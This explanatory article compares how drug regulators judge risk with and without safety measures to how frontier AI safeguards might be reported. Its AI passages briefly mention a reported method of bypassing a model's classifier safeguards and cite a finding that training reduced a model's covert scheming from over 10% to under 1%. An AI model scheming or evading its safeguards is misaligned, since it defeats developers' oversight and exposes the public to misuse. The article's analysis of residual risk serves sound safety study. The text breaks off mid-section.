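# Reporting the safety of frontier AI models before and after safeguards: what medicines regulation can teach

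## What is residual risk, and why compare medicines with AI models?

Residual risk is the risk that a product still poses when its safeguards are in place. The idea comes from safety engineering, and it matters most for products that would be too dangerous to sell without them. Whoever allows such a product is allowing the product and its safeguards together. Some medicines are such products, as are some of the most capable AI models.

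Thalidomide is the best-known medicine of the kind. In the late 1950s doctors prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. It later proved useful against a painful complication of leprosy and against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same molecule for the leprosy complication, under a rule for drugs that are safe to use only with restricted distribution. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

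Claude Fable 5, an AI model that the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, is in a similar position. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to do serious damage. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use of a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or restricting who gets access. In April, the company had given the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in under three months the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release.

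Anthropic attributes the change to better safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and redirect them to a weaker model. Selected organisations received the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the company can offer Fable to all users because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

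A regulator who approves a drug like thalidomide on conditions has judged, at least implicitly, that its harms would outweigh its benefits without those conditions but not with them. One could ask an AI developer to make and disclose the same two judgements about a model, with and without its safeguards. Can this work when the safeguards are software, which a determined person may bypass or remove?

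### Risk before and after protection

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the international standard usually cited as ISO 14971, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. Unmitigated risk is the risk a product would pose with no protective measures in force. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the measures in force, including the risk from cases in which they fail. A measure can fail because it does not work well enough or because nobody applied it. The second kind of failure lowers coverage, which is the share of a product's risk-bearing uses in which the measure is in force. For a safety test that patients need before they take a drug, coverage is the share of at-risk patients who get the test.

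A simple formula ties these quantities together:

residual risk = unmitigated risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness where applied)

Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug that, without precautions, would seriously harm 2% of them, or 200 people. A test can identify most of the vulnerable patients in time, and it prevents 80% of cases where doctors use it. Doctors use it for 70% of patients, so the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 88 remaining cases. If they used it for 95% of patients, 48 cases would remain.

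| | 70% of patients tested | 95% of patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to expect among tested patients, if the test did nothing | 140 | 190 |
| Cases the test prevents | 112 | 152 |
| Cases left among tested patients | 28 | 38 |
| Cases among untested patients | 60 | 10 |
| Residual cases | 88 | 48 |

Coverage matters more here than one might guess. A perfect test at 70% coverage would still leave 60 cases, all among the 3,000 untested patients. The imperfect test at 95% coverage would leave fewer.

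Whether 88 cases are tolerable depends on how much the drug helps the other patients. The benefit-risk balance is a regulator's judgement of whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use and population. Regulators seldom reduce this balance to one number, but suppose they decided that the invented drug's benefits justified at most 100 cases. The drug would fail without the test, at 200 cases, but would pass with it if coverage were at least 62.5%, so approving the drug would mean relying on enough doctors to order the test.

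The formula assumes that untested patients run the same risk as tested ones, which may not be true. Suppose the 3,000 untested patients are frailer, or see a doctor less often, and 4% of them come to harm. They account for 120 of the 200 cases, and the test prevents 64 of the other 80. The residual is then 136 cases, well over the limit, even though the drug, the test and the share of patients tested (70%) are unchanged. To correct the formula, we have to measure coverage as a share of expected harm instead of a share of patients. The test reached people who carried 40% of the expected harm, and 200 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) is 136. This is why the definition refers to "risk-bearing uses". The difference will matter more where people choose to stay outside a measure's reach.

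This arithmetic counts only cases, so it misses the benefit of a measure that makes a harm milder without making it rarer. It also leaves out the measure's own drawbacks. A test can frighten people away from a drug they need, and a safeguard on an AI model can block legitimate work. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests; on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Such drawbacks belong in the benefit-risk balance even when the residual risk looks very low.

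### Where the term comes from

The most explicit definition in the health field comes from medical devices. ISO (2019) defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk control measures have been implemented", and credits the wording to ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide for people who write safety standards for devices. Under the 2019 standard, the manufacturer estimates each risk, reduces it, evaluates what is left, and finally judges the overall residual risk of the device. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable.

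*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, describes what happens when a device's overall residual risk is too high. The manufacturer adds control measures, changes the device, or narrows its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of this suffices, the manufacturer must abandon development. If the device does pass, the manufacturer must tell users about any significant residual risks in the documents that come with it. This duty covers only the risk that remains after safeguards, so a surgeon learns what risks the finished device still carries, which is what a surgeon needs, but not necessarily how dangerous it would be if a protective feature stopped working.

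The standard's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is also relevant to AI. ISO asks manufacturers to consider such misuse, meaning use that they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The definition covers intentional misuse as well as mistakes, so residual risk can include the risk from people who misuse a product on purpose. Device makers, however, usually think more about carelessness or improvisation than about attacks.

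Pharmaceutical companies know the term from quality risk management, a different part of their work. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry agree on common technical guidelines, adopted its guideline Q9 on the subject in 2005. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 on quality risk management* (2015) describes risk acceptance as either "a formal decision to accept the residual risk" or a passive decision in which nobody specifies the residual risks. The distinction is useful because a company can accept a risk without ever having said what it was. The current revision, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), omits this description from the corresponding passage but still lists the acceptability of residual risk after controls among the decisions a company has to make.

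Q9, however, deals with the quality of a medicine, including contamination, faulty batches and, in the revision, shortages caused by manufacturing problems. Both versions describe the risk to quality as only one component of the overall risk. Thalidomide's danger to a foetus is not a quality risk in this sense, because a perfectly made tablet poses the same danger.

The rules on medicines describe dangers like that one in different terms. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) is the EU's guidance on risk minimisation measures, which companies set out in a risk management plan (RMP). The agency defines such a measure as an intervention to prevent adverse reactions or to reduce their occurrence, severity or impact on the patient. These measures are meant to help keep the medicine's risk-benefit balance positive, which is required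 for granting and maintaining an authorisation. The module's own definitions do not include residual risk. The US also weighs benefits against risks. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can require a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when one is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

The difference affects which drugs are approved. Regulators who weigh benefit against risk can approve a drug with a very large residual risk, as they do with many cancer drugs, because the disease is worse. They can also reject a drug with a small residual risk because it does little good. The medicines rules require a judgment about whether the benefit outweighs the residual risk, but they don't require anyone to publish the size of either.

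### The same two quantities for an AI model

The AI debate is mostly about frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the common definition of these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a model can stop counting as frontier without changing.

To estimate the unmitigated risk of such a model, a developer has to test it without its safeguards. This is harder than giving a drug without the accompanying test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model for several goals at once, including refusal, so there may never have been an earlier version without safeguards. The developer must then make one specially, usually called a helpful-only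 model, which does not refuse requests, so that testers can see what the model can do. Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its cyber partners, and it planned a separate programme for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place.

One reason to report both results, even though the public only ever uses the safeguarded version, is that residual risk alone doesn't show how much a product depends on its safeguards. At 95% coverage, the invented drug harms 48 patients in 10,000. A second drug that harmed the same number with no safety test would have the same residual risk. But if the testing programme lapsed, the first drug would harm 200 patients in 10,000, while the second would still harm 48.

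Bowen and colleagues make the corresponding argument for AI models. If a model has no dangerous abilities even without safeguards, poor refusal is mainly a warning about its successors, and the model may still be fit for release. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through its own servers, where it controls the safeguards. The developer should not release it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The right release decision can therefore differ for two models with identical refusal scores, and only the "before" result shows which decision is right for each. Bowen and colleagues also argue that the "after" result sets only a lower limit on the harm an adversary could do, since no tester can find every way around a safeguard.

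Fable 5 shows how the formula's terms might apply to a real system. Its unmitigated risk is the harm people would do with the model without safeguards. If the classifiers check every request that reaches Fable, coverage among its users is close to complete for the topics the classifiers monitor. For cybersecurity, coverage is zero among the partners who use Mythos 5, where Anthropic relies on choosing the users instead. (The 5% of sessions in which safeguards triggered measures how often they acted, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, rather than coverage.) Effectiveness is harder to estimate, because although the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

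Outside the tests, people were able to bypass the safeguards. Three days after the launch, a US government directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which it considered minor (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that the models had returned and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, while the formula needs a figure for all the attempts people will actually make.

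The harms also differ in kind. The drug formula counts many separate injuries, whereas much of the concern about frontier models is about a single rare disaster. The formula still works if a probability replaces the count. If a model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards, safeguards with the invented test's 70% coverage and 80% effectiveness would reduce that chance to 0.88%. But no one can check such a number against 10,000 patients. Feakins and colleagues add that if the disaster is the end of humanity, the severity term seems to become infinite, and then even a negligible probability does not make the product small.

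They nonetheless think that residual risk is a workable idea for frontier AI. As one example, they cite a report by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research that a training method could cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains may then count as residual risk that the developer accepts. They object, however, that much of the work on AI safety arguments treats a model as safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but they base the claim of safety on decisions made throughout design and operation, and they keep revising it until the engine goes out of service. On this view, "before" and "after" figures from the week of release are useful evidence, but they start to go out of date as soon as people begin using the model.

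## How do regulators judge a medicine with and without its safety measures?

Medicines regulators make a formal decision when they approve a drug, then keep revising their judgement for as long as it is on sale. In both the EU and the US, the approval decision concerns the drug together with its safety measures. Regulators have to consider the drug without those measures to decide which ones to require, but neither procedure includes a separate ruling on the drug alone. An outsider who wants to know what regulators concluded about the drug alone usually has to infer it from the conditions they imposed.

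### The European procedure

A company that applies for an EU marketing authorisation submits a risk management plan (RMP) with the application. Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Management Plans*, describe its core parts from the viewpoint of the drug company Janssen, where they worked. The safety specification sets out the medicine's known and suspected harms and the gaps in the company's knowledge. The pharmacovigilance plan describes how the company will learn more. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring and study of a medicine's harms, mostly after it goes on sale. The risk minimisation plan describes how the company will prevent the harms or make them milder.

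The safety specification sorts safety concerns into three groups. The examples below come from the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2018), a template that shows companies what to write.

| Safety concern | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Important identified risk | There is enough evidence that the medicine causes a harm, and the harm matters for the benefit-risk balance | Severe loss of white blood cells and fatal infections in trials of a new oral drug |
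| Important potential risk | There is evidence for suspecting such a harm, but not enough to conclude that the medicine causes it | Cancer in animals at doses relevant to people, when the study was too short or too small to settle the matter |
| Missing information | Too little is known about a use or a group of patients, and there is a scientific reason to expect different results there | Patients with severe kidney disease, whom the company left out of its trials but who may take the drug |

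In the infection example, the product information recommends regular blood counts, which could catch the problem early. The EMA still counts serious infections as an important risk because patients will probably take the drug outside hospital, where it is unclear whether the precaution will work, partly because it may not reach every patient. If people could deliberately abuse a drug, with addiction and fatal overdoses as the likely result, the company should also list this as an important potential risk, even if nobody has abused the drug yet.

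For each important risk, the company gives the frequency, with a confidence interval and the source of the data. It describes which patients are most at risk and how predictable and preventable the harm is, and it estimates how many cases to expect once the drug is in general use. One heading in the template, "impact on the risk-benefit balance", is close to a before-and-after comparison. There the company describes the risk's actual impact and the impact it expects after further study or with risk minimisation measures in place. However, the company can answer in words, because the EMA does not ask for separate rates with and without the measures.

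The list of concerns may also omit some of the drug's unmitigated risks. Companies may leave out harms that are minor next to the disease, such as reversible hair loss from a drug for a life-threatening cancer. They may also leave out a serious harm if doctors already guard against it routinely. The EMA gives the example of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Companies can also remove a harm from the list later. Esslinger and colleagues explain that Janssen removes an identified risk once the company has studied it fully and the precautions have become standard clinical practice. After Janssen reviewed its existing plans in this way, most of its products had substantially fewer listed safety concerns, and the authorities agreed with nearly all the changes.

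A planning document can reasonably leave out dangers that doctors have learned to manage, because they need no further planning. But a drug may then have a short list either because it has few dangers or because doctors have learned to manage the ones it has.

The pharmacovigilance plan deals with the uncertainty in the list. Every company must collect and analyse reports of adverse reactions. For some concerns, the regulator also requires studies with due dates, and it can make these studies conditions of the authorisation. In one invented entry in the template, a company follows patients with lupus in a registry for at least five years and counts serious infections, psychiatric events and cancers. Other studies test the safety measures.

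The risk minimisation plan separates routine measures from additional ones. Routine measures, which apply to almost every medicine, are the written information for doctors and patients, the labelling, the pack size, and the legal status (whether a patient needs a prescription). They can be quite demanding. For example, the information for doctors may call for regular liver tests.

Additional measures either reinforce this information or control how people use the drug. A company may have to supply a checklist for doctors or a card for patients to carry. Under stricter measures, the regulator can require prescribers to obtain a special qualification, hospitals to have accreditation, or one health professional to receive a patient's test results from another. The European Medicines Agency also lists systems that trace a medicine from the factory to where the patient receives it.

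In the 2024 revision of its guidance on these measures (GVP Module XVI), the EMA expects routine measures to deal with most risks. Regulators should require additional measures only if they consider them necessary to keep the risk-benefit balance positive. To apply this rule, a regulator must consider how the drug would fare with routine measures alone. In the RMP, the company must justify each additional measure and state how it will judge whether the measure has succeeded.

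### The American procedure

The US FDA approves a drug if it is safe and effective for the uses, and under the conditions, on its label. According to *REMS* (2019), the FDA's guidance on when a drug needs a special safety programme, a drug is safe if its benefits outweigh its harms, given how likely each effect is and how much it matters medically. A safe drug can therefore still carry risks. For most drugs, prescribing information is enough to manage them. When it isn't, the FDA can require a special safety programme, called a REMS, under a power Congress gave it in 2007.

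The FDA considers whether any particular risk outweighs the drug's benefits, and whether measures beyond the label are necessary to make the benefits outweigh the risks. There are three possible outcomes:

| Do benefits outweigh risks with the label alone? | Do they with a REMS? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No need to ask | Approve without a REMS |
| No | Yes | Approve with a REMS |
| No | No | Refuse, or consider seeking withdrawal if the drug is already on sale |

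The law requires the FDA to weigh six factors when it decides whether a new drug needs a REMS:

- how serious the known or potential adverse events are, and how often the same events occur anyway among the people likely to take the drug
- the benefit to expect from the drug
- how serious the disease is
- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, meaning that its active ingredient has never been on the US market
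- how long treatment lasts
- how many people are likely to use it, including for purposes the FDA has not approved

No single factor is decisive. One of the FDA's examples is a drug that treats a slow-growing cancer over the long term but can cause fatal disturbances of the heart rhythm. The FDA might conclude that this risk outweighs the benefit without a REMS, and then require a programme that teaches prescribers to monitor the heart. The agency gives its judgement both with and without the REMS, but the drug is hypothetical and the example includes no numbers.

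For a new molecular entity, the FDA may require a REMS because it cannot yet tell how common a serious harm is, or even whether the drug causes it. Its judgement of the drug without the programme is then provisional. The harms might outweigh the benefits, and the agency does not want patients to be harmed while it finds out.

A REMS may require only a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing health professionals. The more demanding components are called "elements to assure safe use". Under these, the FDA can require special training or certification for prescribers, or certification for pharmacies. It can restrict the drug to settings such as hospitals, or require pharmacies to see a laboratory result before dispensing it. It can also require doctors to monitor every patient, or every patient to join a registry. These elements are for effective drugs with a specific serious risk, when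 the drug "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless," they are in place. By requiring them, the FDA very nearly states explicitly that the drug would be unacceptable without them.

The programme places burdens on patients, which affect the verdict on the medicine with its safety measures in place. The FDA tries to avoid delaying treatment for people with serious diseases, and considers whether patients live in rural areas or otherwise have trouble reaching a doctor. A registry that kept half the eligible patients from getting an effective drug would reduce the drug's benefits as well as its harms.

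The FDA treats risk and risk management as parts of one assessment. The guidance describes a cycle of assessing the drug's benefit-risk balance, introducing tools to reduce the risk, evaluating the tools and reassessing the balance, and then adjusting the tools. The agency's Benefit-Risk Framework, a structured summary that its reviewers write for new drugs, also puts "risk and risk management" under a single heading, with separate headings for the disease, the existing treatments and the benefit. A reviewer can describe the drug's unmanaged risk under that heading, but the approval decision depends on how dangerous the drug is once doctors manage the risk.

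### The verdict behind a condition

If regulators follow these rules, then whenever they impose an additional measure or an element to assure safe use, they have also judged that without it the drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks, or at least that they could not be confident of this. Reading a condition this way has some complications.

Both regulators compare a drug under special restrictions with the same drug under ordinary ones, where a doctor still prescribes it and the label still carries warnings. They don't consider what would happen if anyone could buy it unlabelled in a supermarket, which would be much more dangerous for many drugs. So the implied verdict on a drug "without the measures" is about the risk that remains under ordinary medical practice, which is lower than the risk with no protection at all.

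A condition of approval may also combine several safety measures. If the FDA requires trained prescribers, a blood test and a registry, we can infer that it considered the label alone insufficient, but not that it would reject the drug if the registry closed and the blood tests continued.

Regulators may have no data on the drug without the measures. The FDA notes that its choice of REMS elements can depend on which of them the company already used in its clinical trials. Suppose every trial patient had a monthly liver test and stopped the drug at the first abnormal result. The trial would then show the rate of liver failure only with the measure in force. To measure the rate without it, the company would have had to give patients the drug without testing them, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow if the danger was already known. AI developers, by contrast, can test a model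 without its safeguards before anyone outside the company uses it.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (brand name Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which inflammation damages the brain and spinal cord. It may work by keeping inflammatory white blood cells out of the brain. It is a good case for comparing the two verdicts because the FDA first allowed it on the market with ordinary safety measures and later only with special ones. The FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2006) presents the evidence to the agency's outside advisers.

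The FDA first approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004, using first-year results from two two-year trials. In one trial, patients on natalizumab alone averaged 0.25 relapses a year, compared with 0.74 on placebo. This was about twice the effect of the existing first-line drugs. In the other trial, adding natalizumab helped patients who were still having relapses on Avonex, an interferon. The FDA approved the drug early partly because it could be added to another treatment. About 1,600 MS patients had taken natalizumab, for a median of 20 months, and its side effects seemed acceptable.

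In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, told the FDA that two patients in the Avonex trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral infection of the brain that almost always kills or severely disables. Biogen withdrew the drug on 28 February. By then about 7,000 patients had received it outside the trials, each with at most three monthly doses. The company reviewed everyone who had taken natalizumab during its development and found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. (In a later public notice the FDA gave three cases as the reason for the withdrawal, but only two were known at the time.)

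By early 2006, the full two-year results showed that 17% of patients who took natalizumab alone had become measurably more disabled, compared with 29% on placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated for two years, about 120 fewer would become more disabled, and there would be roughly 1,000 fewer relapses. Investigators who re-examined more than 3,000 trial patients put the risk of PML at about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months' treatment.

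Deciding whether to approve the drug was harder than it looks from those figures. With only three cases, the confidence interval for the PML risk ran from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, and nobody knew how the risk would change over longer treatment. All three patients had also taken other drugs that affect the immune system, so the FDA could not tell whether natalizumab was safer on its own. The combination with Avonex, which had once counted in the drug's favour, now looked dangerous. The harms also differed greatly in severity, because a relapse usually passes, at least in part, and PML usually does not. Many people with MS have a relatively mild disease, and for them even a small risk of PML might be too much. The agency concluded that "it is unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable".

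Biogen proposed to bring natalizumab back with TOUCH, a voluntary programme to educate doctors and patients. The FDA objected that participation should be mandatory, and Biogen then proposed a registry that every patient and prescriber would have to join. In the same document, the agency called a risk minimisation plan "essential" if the drug returned, but admitted it was unclear how useful the obvious precautions were, such as regular brain scans and blood tests for the virus. It hoped the plan would reduce the risk but had no evidence that it would.

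In March 2006, the advisory committee voted unanimously for natalizumab's return and recommended mandatory registration with periodic follow-up, according to Katz's presentation on the FDA neurology division's experience. The members disagreed about who should get the drug. Psychiatric Times' *FDA advisory panel recommends approval* reported that five of the twelve advised against offering it as a first treatment.

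The FDA allowed sales to resume on 5 June 2006. In the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the agency described the terms:

- Only registered prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it.
- Each patient had a brain scan before treatment, to help doctors distinguish PML from MS later.
- Doctors evaluated patients three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that, and reported regularly to Biogen.
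- Patients were to take natalizumab alone, and only if other MS treatments had not worked well enough or they could not tolerate them.

The agency also said there was no known way to prevent or cure PML, and that no one could predict who would get it. So the scans and check-ups could at best help doctors notice an infection early and stop the drug. The restrictions on who should take it did more to change the balance of benefit and risk. They kept the drug away from people on a combination that might be riskier and from people who could do well on a safer drug, which left patients who had more to gain.

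The earlier formula, in which a measure prevents a certain share of cases, therefore describes this programme badly. Much of the difference between natalizumab with and without its restrictions is in who takes it. The FDA also could not put a number on its judgement of the drug, with or without the programme, because it considered the risk poorly quantified and the value of the monitoring unclear. It still had to decide, and it made the programme a condition of the drug's return to the market.

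### What later figures show

Doctors can now predict much better which patients are at risk of PML. Most people who get PML on natalizumab already carry the JC virus, which causes it, and a blood test can detect antibodies to the virus. The FDA cleared such a test on 20 January 2012 and added risk figures to the drug's label. Besides antibodies, the known risk factors are earlier treatment with immunosuppressants, which weaken the immune system, and long treatment with natalizumab, particularly beyond two years. *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* estimates the risk for patients at lowest and highest risk, from a time when about 100,000 patients had taken the drug.

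| Patients | Estimated cases of PML per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Trial patients, average of 18 months' treatment (2006 estimate) | about 1 |
| No antibodies to the virus (2012 estimate) | 0.09 or fewer |
| Antibodies, earlier immunosuppressants and 25 to 48 months' treatment (2012 estimate) | about 11 |

The average risk of 1 in 1,000 had obscured a more than hundredfold difference between patients. Many people with active MS would accept the risk for a patient without antibodies, but a patient with all three risk factors has roughly a 1% chance of a disease that usually kills or disables, and might reasonably choose another drug.

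The estimates have since become more detailed. The EMA's *Assessment report* (2016) explains that the agency reviewed the drug again because knowledge was growing quickly about the size of the risk, antibodies, and diagnosing PML before symptoms appear. The EMA (2016) then published risk figures for patients with antibodies, based on four studies with 21,696 participants and broken down by length of treatment and earlier use of immunosuppressants. For patients who had never used immunosuppressants, it also gave figures by antibody level. In 2011, before the antibody test was available, the FDA had already decided to show the incidence of PML for separate periods of treatment instead of the cumulative risk beyond a certain length of exposure, so that doctors could better judge how the risk depends on duration.

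Biogen also publishes the figures for patients. Its page *Safety considerations* puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 for people without antibodies. It puts the overall risk at no more than 0.7%, based on 100,000 US patients over eight years. The page advises people to keep having the test, because 3% to 8% of relapsing MS patients without antibodies develop them each year.

The figures of 11 and 0.09 are for different patients under broadly the same system, so they are not a "before" and an "after". Since June 2006, Americans have been able to get natalizumab only through the TOUCH programme, so the US figures are for a drug with its programme in force. No similar group took it for years without the programme. The 7,000 people who received it during its months of ordinary sale came closest, but they had at most three doses, and the risk rises mainly with long treatment. Even after two decades, the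 risk without the programme therefore has to be estimated by argument.

The figures help a doctor who knows a patient's antibody status decide whether that patient should take the risk, which was impossible in 2006. Disclosing the residual risk in detail has therefore become a way to reduce it.

### What the public can read

In the EU, the EMA published only summaries of most RMPs until 2023. Since 20 October 2023, according to the EMA's *Risk management plans*, it has published the main body of the plan for every medicine that goes through its central procedure, both at first authorisation and when the company updates the plan. It also publishes two annexes, one with the questionnaires for following up adverse reactions and one with details of the additional safety measures. It has stopped publishing summaries, but the old ones are still available.

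The change matters to anyone looking for the two verdicts because people outside the agency can now read the company's sections on each risk's frequency, preventability and impact on the benefit-risk balance, except where the EMA has removed personal data or commercial secrets. These sections are in the plan's main body, and the EMA's template did not mark them for inclusion in the summary. The summary reproduced the company's evidence for each risk and its account of who was most vulnerable. The policy does not cover medicines approved by national authorities. The contents of the plans may also change, because the EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* includes a revision of the guidance on risk management systems.

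Alongside the RMP, the EMA publishes a European public assessment report for each centrally authorised medicine, with the regulators' own evaluation and a plain-language summary. This report is the natural place to look for a statement that the benefits outweigh the risks only under certain conditions, because the company writes the RMP, even though regulators assess it.

The FDA publishes labels and many of its scientific reviews, along with briefing papers when it consults an advisory committee. Its first clinical review of natalizumab was on its website by 2006. The drug's current *Highlights of Prescribing Information* opens with a boxed warning about PML and the three risk factors. The label lists what a doctor should weigh, but the FDA's reasons for considering a mandatory programme essential are in the earlier briefing document.

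The FDA's verdicts on natalizumab with and without its safety measures are public, but only in words. The agency doubted that the balance of benefits and risks was acceptable for many patients, insisted on a mandatory programme, and then approved the drug with one. There is no corresponding pair of figures, and the agency lacked the data to produce one. A single drug cannot show what regulators usually publish, and natalizumab probably has a fuller record than most because its withdrawal was so controversial. But neither the EMA's template nor the FDA's guidance on REMS requires separate risk estimates with and without the special measures.

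## Do those measures work once a medicine is in use?

When regulators approve a drug on condition of a safety measure, their judgement of residual risk depends partly on a prediction of how doctors and patients will behave. If the measure is a blood test, for example, doctors have to read the warning, remember it and order the test, and patients have to turn up for it. Regulators can't observe much of this before the drug goes on sale, because doctors in clinical trials follow a protocol and someone checks that they do. Data from ordinary practice can later show that the prediction was wrong.

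### Checking a measure step by step

Under GVP Module XVI, the European Medicines Agency's guidance on risk minimisation, evaluators check whether a measure reached the right people, whether those people learned about the risk and acted as intended, and whether fewer patients then came to harm or the harm was milder. The measurements in this table are based on the agency's examples.

| Step | What a study might measure | What a good result leaves open |
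|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of doctors and patients who received the material | Whether they read it |
| Knowledge | Share who can recall the risk and the precaution | Whether they act on it |
| Behaviour | Share of patients who get the recommended test, or share of patients the label excludes who get the drug anyway | Whether the precaution prevents harm |
| Health | Rate of the adverse reaction, or of pregnancies during treatment with a drug that can harm a foetus | Whether the measure caused the change |

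Losses at each step compound. The invented drug from earlier would harm 200 patients in 10,000 without its safety test. Suppose the company's letter reaches 95% of doctors, 90% of those take in the message, and 80% of those order the test. If all the doctors have similar patients, coverage is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%, and about 91 patients are harmed. A regulator who mistook the 95% for coverage would expect 48. If only 70% of the doctors who took in the message ordered the test, 104 patients would be harmed, more than the 100 that the regulators in the example would accept.

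Evaluators can study behaviour with prescription records, insurance claims or patients' charts, and the agency considers such quantitative data particularly important. Interviews can then help explain why a measure failed. Changes in health are harder to interpret because a new clinical guideline, a change in what insurers pay for, a pandemic or a burst of media attention can alter the number of injuries even when the measure stays the same.

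The guidance suggests a first evaluation within 12 to 24 months after regulators add the measure to the drug's authorisation, which gives hospitals and clinics time to change their routines. An overall evaluation should follow within four years. That is a long time to rely on an untested forecast, although companies must also include any results in their periodic safety reports.

Companies should decide in advance what will count as success, and may agree the indicators with the regulator and write them into the risk management plan. They can base a threshold on earlier data about the same drug, or on what happened with similar risks or patients. The agency lists other considerations, such as how serious the harm is, whether patients have alternatives, and what level of risk society accepts from other technologies. It accepts that too little may be known to set a threshold, but without one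 a company can argue afterwards that almost any result is good enough. If a result falls below the threshold, the company may have to find out why and the regulator may act, though a penalty is not automatic.

Evaluators may also have to look for unintended effects. Doctors who read a warning may switch patients to a less safe drug or leave them untreated. They may also withhold the medicine from patients the warning did not cover, which the agency calls a spill-over effect. Harm to these patients would not appear in a count of the drug's adverse reactions, so a measure could seem to succeed while making some people worse off.

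Such studies are mandatory only for some drugs. If a drug has only routine measures, regulators generally rely on ordinary safety monitoring. The cases below predate the current version of the guidance, which took effect in August 2024.

### What the FDA could find out

In the US, the FDA had trouble getting the evidence it needed. In 2013, the Office of Inspector General, a watchdog within the FDA's parent department, reviewed the REMS programmes. According to Drug Topics' *OIG examines overall effectiveness of FDA's REMS program* (2013), the review covered 99 programmes that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2011. It also examined 49 of the companies' own assessments. Applied Clinical Trials' *OIG Says FDA Lacks Comprehensive REMS Data* (2013) reports that the reviewers checked whether these assessments were complete and on time, and whether they indicated that the programmes were meeting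 their goals.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013) found that the FDA did not have comprehensive data on whether safety programmes for medicines worked. Some companies had not submitted the information for their assessments. The FDA could make a safety programme a condition of sale, but it could only request specific information about the programme's effectiveness, not require it.

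The Inspector General made seven recommendations, and the FDA agreed with six. One was that if the FDA could not tell whether a programme was meeting its goals, it should work with the company to get the missing information without waiting for the next scheduled assessment.

The question still matters because most of these programmes now restrict how people use the drug. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* counted 63 drugs or drug classes with a REMS in May 2023, of which 59 had elements to assure safe use. It reported mixed evidence on whether such programmes work.

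### Fast-acting fentanyl

One well-documented programme covers fast-acting forms of fentanyl, a very potent opioid. They include tablets, lozenges and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth. The FDA approved them only for cancer patients who have bursts of severe pain despite taking other opioids around the clock. These patients' bodies are used to opioids. In someone without that tolerance, any dose could fatally suppress breathing.

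The FDA approved a REMS for the whole class in December 2011, and it began in March 2012. Prescribers, pharmacists and patients had to certify that they understood the risks and the proper use. For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used a freedom of information request to get 4,877 pages of documents on the REMS, including the manufacturers' assessment reports and the FDA's responses over about five years.

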